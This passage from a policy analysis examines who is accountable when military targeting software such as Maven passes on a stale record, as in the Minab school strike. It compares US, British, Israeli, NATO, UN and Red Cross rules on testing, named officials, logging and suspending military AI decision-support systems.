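Several rules already apply to Maven. The Pentagon's ordinary acquisition policies call for testing, commanders must still verify their targets, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting standards require each command to limit the age of its intelligence. But no published rule appears to require that, before anyone uses targeting software, a named senior official certify that it will show an officer when a record is old.

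### The civilian-harm policy

A separate policy covers civilian harm regardless of how planners found the target. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike, and the Pentagon issued a standing instruction in December 2023. The plan called for staff to advise commanders about civilians near a target, measures to prevent misidentification, and a standard way to assess reports of civilian deaths.

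These duties apply more closely to the Minab strike than the rules on autonomous weapons do. An adviser looking for signs of civilian life on the block would probably have noticed the playground, regardless of what the database recorded. But the policy relies on people to do that work, and the Pentagon had cut most of those jobs before the strike. The policy also gives more guidance on how commanders should plan and investigate attacks than on how to test software.

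### The 2026 strategy and the case for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that puts the department on a wartime footing and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. According to GAO, it set new timelines for developing AI and told the department to measure new tools by their effect on the mission.

The 2026 strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI". In the 2022 pathway, the term meant designing, testing and using AI in line with the five ethical principles. That definition is about whether a system works and who is responsible for it. The 2026 strategy instead emphasises models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion in purchasing. This is largely about whether a supplier can restrict a model's use. A model could meet the new standard and still leave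 a warning about old intelligence out of a summary. GAO still treats the five principles as the basis of responsible AI, so the department now has two ideas of what the term requires.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the administration's reasons for adopting military AI quickly. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers, and contends that competitors were meanwhile using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The administration also expects AI to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises robust, controllable systems with clear lines of accountability.

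Delay can lead to civilian deaths. If the checks that Palantir added to Maven after the strike had been ready in February, they might have revealed the school. A review that held back such a tool for a year would have done harm that is hard to see or count. But this is a reason to field tools that work, and an armed force finds out which ones work by testing them. The 2022 pathway also presented testing as a way to speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use a system they have reason to trust.

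### Whether the directive changed in 2026

The June memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is the latest available, although the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of updating the directive quickly. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit them if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. His concern was reasonable because each of the directive's main safeguards takes time, but the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove any of them.

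The privacy group EPIC takes a harsher view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does contain new requirements as well as orders to hurry. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and to develop training that covers its limitations, and 90 days to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems. That policy could matter more for decision support than the revised directive, because it need not be limited to weapons.

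The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The restriction covered decision-support software because it applied to the task, whether or not the software was part of a weapon. The guidance was apparently still in force, at least formally, when American missiles hit the school in February.

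Accountability is one of the four "pillars" of the 2026 memorandum, but the memorandum uses the word narrowly. The accountability section prohibits the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for meeting those obligations. It does not mention civilians killed because of a mistaken target. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. This follows the traditional view that commanders answer for an attack.

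### What the Government Accountability Office found

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon oversees responsible AI, which a Senate committee had requested two years earlier. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The systems the GAO described included Maven. The Chief Digital and AI Officer had supported responsible AI since 2022 but faced problems with collaboration and staffing.

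The GAO made two recommendations to that officer:

1. Define who does what, and how often members meet, in the forum where the department discusses and resolves problems with responsible AI.
2. Address the shortage of people and skills for this work.

It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar AI issues, which the department had been slow to act on. For example, the GAO had asked it to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but according to GAO, it had sent no further information by September 2025.

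The Pentagon's inspector general had found similar problems in November 2024, reporting that the chief AI office was overdue in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. As a result, the office's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department, and there was confusion over how they differed from those of the chief information officer. In August 2025 the Pentagon put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the AI office, whose head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The move may have brought the office closer to the engineers who build AI, but it also put another official between its head and the department's leaders.

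Regular meetings would not have revealed the school in Minab, but the findings suggest that the Pentagon would struggle to say which qualified person had checked that users of a system such as Maven understood its limits. Because the department cannot identify its AI specialists, it will also find it hard to judge whether it has enough of them.

### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence authorization act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the text.

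The committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Under Senator Kelly's amendment, systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would put Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override the June memorandum. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to nine. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

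Putting the directive into law would stop a defense secretary from weakening it with a new memo. It could also make the directive's exclusion of decision support harder to change. "Ultimate human responsibility" would add little in a case like Minab if it means only that a person must approve each strike.

The committee's more detailed duties are more promising. They would require:

- human supervision, with a way to intervene or stop the system
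- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets
- testing under realistic conditions, overseen by the Pentagon's independent testing office
- a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository could help the department learn from errors that people catch in time, such as the flawed report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. But Minab might not qualify as a system failure if Maven worked as designed. The testing office would also need money for its new duties, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

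How far these rules would reach beyond weapons is uncertain and depends on how the law defines the systems it covers. The Arms Control Association describes them as a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Supervision, manual control and a means of stopping the system are typical requirements for a weapon, but records of how a system selected a target would be just as useful for Maven. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps in Congress but conclude that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

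The committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own version on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Congress still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it could become law.

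The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The headings in its title on research and testing include deputy directors for the independent testing office, a repository for test and evaluation, and a trial of tools that protect the data in AI systems. None of those headings mentions human responsibility or records of target selection. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's AI rules in another title.

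### Applying the rules to a stale target

Suppose a database describes a school as a barracks, and targeting software passes the record to an officer without a warning. The table shows whether each text would require a test of the software, a named official to answer for it, or a log.

| Text and status | Test | Named official | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles, in force since February 2020 | Yes, but only within the software's defined uses | No, staff are responsible in general | Auditable methods and data sources, but no record for each target |
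| Responsible AI pathway, issued in 2022 | Depends on the organisation carrying out the tasks | A lead in each organisation, but not for each system | No specific duty for each target |
| Directive 3000.09, current version from January 2023 | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system | Three senior officials, but only for autonomous weapons | Auditable data sources, if the directive applies |
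| Civilian-harm policy, instruction issued in December 2023 | No specific test of the software | Commanders, for the operation | Records of reported harm after an attack |
| Presidential memorandum, signed 5 June 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | No specific duty for each target |
| Senate committee's AI rules, reported 16 June 2026, not law | Yes, for covered systems | Senior reviewers, for covered weapons | Yes, for covered systems |

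On the day of the Minab strike, the ethical principles required testing in general, but apparently not of whether Maven revealed that records were old. The guidance that Trump later rescinded would have required testing if staff used AI to estimate civilian casualties at the site, and the public does not know whether they did. Even that test might have missed the problem, because the estimate would have started from the wrong record.

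No text in the table clearly made one person responsible for how Maven handled stale data. The organisation that owned the record had to keep it accurate, and the commander bore the risk of the attack. Maven sat between them. Some users reportedly misunderstood its limits, and no published rule required anyone to certify that users understood the software.

The Senate's proposed log would have done more to help investigators after the strike than to protect the school. If it covered Maven, investigators could see which record had supported the strike, how old that record was and whether a warning had appeared on the screen. The log might not show the analyst's 2019 note, which the system may never have accessed.

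Most of these texts are also internal policies, which officials can waive or replace and victims cannot enforce. The June memorandum expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. An officer who ignores a binding internal rule may face discipline, but only if the rule assigns that officer a definite task. Directive 3000.09 already includes a duty to monitor changes in data inputs, which would suit targeting software. If the Pentagon extended that duty to Maven and named the person responsible, that person would have to deal with a ten-year-old record before the software showed it to a planner.

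## What other armed forces and international agreements require

British defence policy requires named officials to accept the risks of military AI before anyone uses it, even if the software only analyses information or makes recommendations. This policy covers more than the US directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes most decision-support software. Israel has described how its officers approve targets but has not published the procedure. Several international texts now cover analysis software, but all are voluntary. The main binding rule is a 1977 duty to review new weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to software that only advises.

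### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is an internal directive for everyone who develops or uses AI in British defence. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. It is policy, not law. In its covering note, the ministry calls it in many ways an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were unfinished.

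The directive expressly covers object recognition in surveillance systems and AI in decision support tools, so it would apply to a British counterpart of Maven. It exempts common office software only if the material produced with it poses a low risk, so an analyst who used a chatbot to assess a ship's cargo before a boarding operation could not rely on that exemption.

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that all its AI projects have proper checks. The organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Every major organisation has now appointed such an officer, according to the UK Defence Journal, and the ministry published a report on their work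 in 2025.

The rule on handovers applies when a system moves from development to operational use. The officer responsible for the system must make sure that the receiving organisation has its own arrangements for accountability, and that organisation's officer must then understand and accept the risk. Such a rule would have been useful at Minab because someone at Central Command would have had to find out what Maven did not check before staff relied on it.

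Below that level, the directive divides responsibility among several people. A system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator", so managers must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the data used in machine learning. They must also state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use of the system, and recheck this if the use changes. This is a practical response to the problem of many hands because it assigns duties before anything goes wrong.

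Staff rate the risk of each use of AI from minor to critical, and the rating determines who decides whether to approve it. The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, a minister decides on severe and critical risks. Major risks go to a central body such as the committee that approves investments, and the organisation running the project can approve the rest.

These ratings measure residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that counts human review as a safeguard could therefore give a low rating to software that often overlooks changed buildings, and junior managers could then approve it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that human review often does not work as intended. Teams could avoid this problem by measuring how many planted errors their reviewers catch and basing the rating on the result.

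Staff must test a system across its expected operating conditions, including realistic edge cases, and monitor its performance in use. After an update, they must test both new and existing behaviour. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it, although this requirement helps only if someone notices the problem.

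Two of the directive's provisions deal more directly with missing information. When AI advises an operator, staff should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from. For important or risky decisions, a specialist should carry out additional checks on the AI's output. Both provisions are recommendations, so a hurried command could skip them without breaching the directive.

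The directive also requires a record of data's provenance from collection until the AI receives it. If this applied to intelligence used in operations, a target record would have to include its origin and probably its date. But the requirement appears among the rules on machine learning data, so a project team could reasonably read it as covering only training and test data.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the directive. The directive's second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is also not public, so outsiders cannot see how a team rated a targeting system or who accepted its risks.

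### Israel's stated procedures

Israel's armed forces say that AI helps their analysts and does not replace them. A standing Intelligence Directorate procedure requires a trained and authorised analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Any AI tool used in this work must comply with the procedure and the law of war. Commanders make the final decision on an attack.

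Two further safeguards concern the software. The army says it tests a system before allowing it to present recommendations to analysts. The second safeguard is traceability. If nobody can fully explain how the system reached a result, an analyst can instead trace the recommendation back to the intelligence behind it.

Traceability is a reasonable protection against false alarms because an analyst can reject a recommendation that turns out to rest on weak evidence. It helps much less when the analysis misses something. An analyst who traced the Minab target to its source would have found a complete trail to an official database entry describing a naval base, even though the conclusion was wrong.

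Critics say that practice differed from these procedures. Their main example is Lavender, whose lists officers reportedly approved after very brief reviews. The army disputes this. The officers who spoke to +972 also said that the army authorised wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% to be correct. If so, the army did test the system, and the question is who decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable. A sample drawn only from the people Lavender had marked would not measure what the system had missed.

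Israel's procedure specifies the two people who must approve a target, which many published policies do not. It apparently does not specify who is accountable if both follow the procedure but rely on a record that someone else failed to update.

### NATO's principles and China's position

NATO governments adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles closely resemble the Pentagon's and apply to AI in general, including decision support. They call for "clear human responsibility" but do not specify which official should have it. They are political commitments that each member carries out through its own rules.

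The differences between those national rules matter more now that NATO has its own version of Maven, which it bought from Palantir in 2025. An officer from one country may act on a target record from another. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring the British senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI and related data meet British policy. In late 2024 a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Certification would help the British officer more if it covered how a system displays old or conflicting intelligence, as well as how accurately it recognises objects.

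In a December 2021 paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons, China urged governments to keep weapon systems under human control, make sure people can suspend them at any time, and train operators. It also called for an accountability mechanism with humans ultimately responsible. The paper is not binding and is mostly about weapons. No Chinese directive comparable to JSP 936 appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell which officer would answer for it if Chinese analysis software missed something.

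### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement binds the protocol's parties, including Britain and China. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

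Each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. The article doesn't specify which official must carry out the review, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a formal procedure.

Whether the article covers decision support depends on what counts as a means or method of warfare. On the narrow reading, a weapon injures people or damages objects, a means of warfare is a weapon or the system that delivers it, and a method is a way of using them. Software that labels photographs would be none of these. Supporters of this reading can add that lawyers would have to examine maps, radios and weather forecasts if everything that informs an attack needed a weapons review.

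On the broader reading, software that selects and ranks targets can determine whom an army attacks, so it can affect the lawfulness of an attack as much as the choice of missile does. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, argued in the 2020 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that states should review such systems even though they are not weapons themselves. A platform that recommends a target, a unit and a munition is much more closely connected to the attack than a weather forecast is, so the argument about maps and radios is not a strong reason to exempt it.

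A review might still not catch a stale record, because lawyers would ask whether the system's normal use is lawful, and a lawful system can show a wrong entry on a particular day. The duty to verify that entry comes from the separate rules on precautions. But a reviewer could approve the software on conditions, such as that it displays the date of every record and that staff never treat it as their only source. Those conditions would need to be reviewed again if developers later changed how the software ranked conflicting reports.

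JSP 936 largely avoids this dispute because most of its duties apply to systems that use AI, whether or not they legally count as weapons.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and other governments began endorsing it that November. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to West. It is not legally binding. Its definition of AI includes making predictions and generating recommendations, so the declaration covers analysis software.

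The declaration calls for testing within defined uses, senior oversight of high-consequence systems and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Canada and Portugal lead a working group on accountability, which has the task of turning three other measures into best practices:

- Staff should exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use military AI.
- Defence personnel should be able to understand and audit its methods, data sources, design and documentation.
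- People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

West points out that "appropriate care" is not a term from the law of war or international criminal law. She takes it to mean that commanders and operators make a conscious decision for each situation, based on what the system does, their training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. She thinks commanders already have much the same duty. On her reading, an officer who approves a list because the software flagged no problems has not exercised appropriate care.

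The declaration's training measure is directly relevant to Minab. If Central Command staff misunderstood what Maven checked, their training fell short of a standard the United States had written. But no other government can enforce the declaration, and it does not establish who should be held accountable for inadequate training.

The United States presented the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, but the declaration was separate from the summits. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). The blueprint includes command and control, intelligence and surveillance among the military uses of AI, so it covers analysis software. It keeps humans responsible for the effects of AI but does not assign that responsibility to a particular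 post.

According to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*, 61 countries endorsed the blueprint, while 30 others, including China, sent representatives but did not endorse it. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined. *Responsible by Design* (2025) offers governments non-binding guidance from GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit.

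### The United Nations

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. Earlier international talks had dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the resolution as a landmark because it called for an examination of other military uses. The resolution (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace*, 2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which includes developing and maintaining targeting software as well as using it in an attack. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it does not bind states, and it does not specify who should be held accountable when military analysis misses critical information.

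Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN secretary-general published his first report on the subject in 2025. That December the UN General Assembly voted 167 to five, with five abstentions, to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva, according to the United Nations. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against, and Iran abstained. The United States, Israel and Iran went to war the following February.

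The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. It objected in 2025 that the new one could start down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution provided only for an exchange of views and, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a factual summary of it. It did not provide for rules, which a government may reasonably fear will fit the technology badly if they are written early.

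UN members discussed military AI from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described military uses of AI, including Maven's role in finding targets in Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. Participants considered options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) note in *AI in the Military Domain* that some governments do not want the law on military AI spelled out at all.

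A ban on AI in targeting would also remove software that could have helped at Minab, such as a program that compares old records with new images. A narrower agreement could require armed forces to record the age of the intelligence behind each target and to name an official who certifies what the software checks. Governments could exchange those procedures without revealing any targets.

On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. Earlier that month the UN announced an initiative on military AI, which ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Neither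 the resolution nor the initiative creates a legal duty for a commander or a database manager.

Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone further. In November 2026 governments agreed to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). It was unclear whether the regulations would be binding, because of opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

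Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that recommends targets to people. It might also encourage armed forces to keep a nominal human approval step, since that could be enough to place a system outside the treaty.

### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated that call in August (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026). For decision support systems, the ICRC has so far made recommendations, which do not bind states.

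The recommendations appear in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, together with a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that software can help commanders consider more of the available information, as the law requires. But people must make the legal judgments, such as whether a building is a military objective. In the ICRC's view, relying on a single system's output for that judgment is unlikely to satisfy the law.

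The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can understand an output, challenge it, and check it against another source. Users also need training in the system's limits and the practical ability to disregard its advice. Without these safeguards, a system can combine several steps into one recommendation, and the user can do little except decide whether to trust it.

The organisation also recommends that commanders preserve enough time for deliberation. It cites American military guidance on "tactical patience", which means slowing an operation down to reduce civilian casualties. This recommendation conflicts with one of the main reasons armed forces buy these systems, which is to speed up decisions.

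The ICRC holds responsible the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, along with their superiors. It concedes that the way these systems work may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. It does not separately assign responsibility to the people who maintain the data, who may have had the best chance to prevent the system from missing critical information.

### Duties compared

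The table shows which duties each text would place on software that only supports decisions. None of the texts clearly requires a log of what the software showed and left out for each target.

| Text and legal force | Named owner | Testing | User training | Logging | Power to suspend use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, binding on British defence staff as policy | A senior officer in each organisation and an accountable person for each use | Yes, including after updates | Yes | Auditable evidence of risk decisions | Yes, staff must use it if behaviour is unacceptable |
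| Israel's stated procedures, internal orders | An analyst and an intelligence officer for each target | Before the system presents recommendations | Analysts must have training | Recommendations traceable to intelligence | Not stated publicly |
| NATO principles, political commitment | Human responsibility, but no named post | Yes, within defined uses | Not specified | Traceability in general | Yes |
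| China's 2021 position paper, not binding | Humans in general | Safety assessment | Yes | Not specified | Yes, for weapon systems |
| Article 36, binding on parties, coverage disputed | The state | Legal review, which may require tests | No | No | A review can find a use unlawful |
| Political Declaration, not binding | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Yes | Yes, including on automation bias | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Yes |
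| UN resolutions, not binding | No | No specific duty | No specific duty | No | No |
| ICRC recommendations, not binding | Planners, decision-makers and their superiors | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Not specified | Users can disregard an output |
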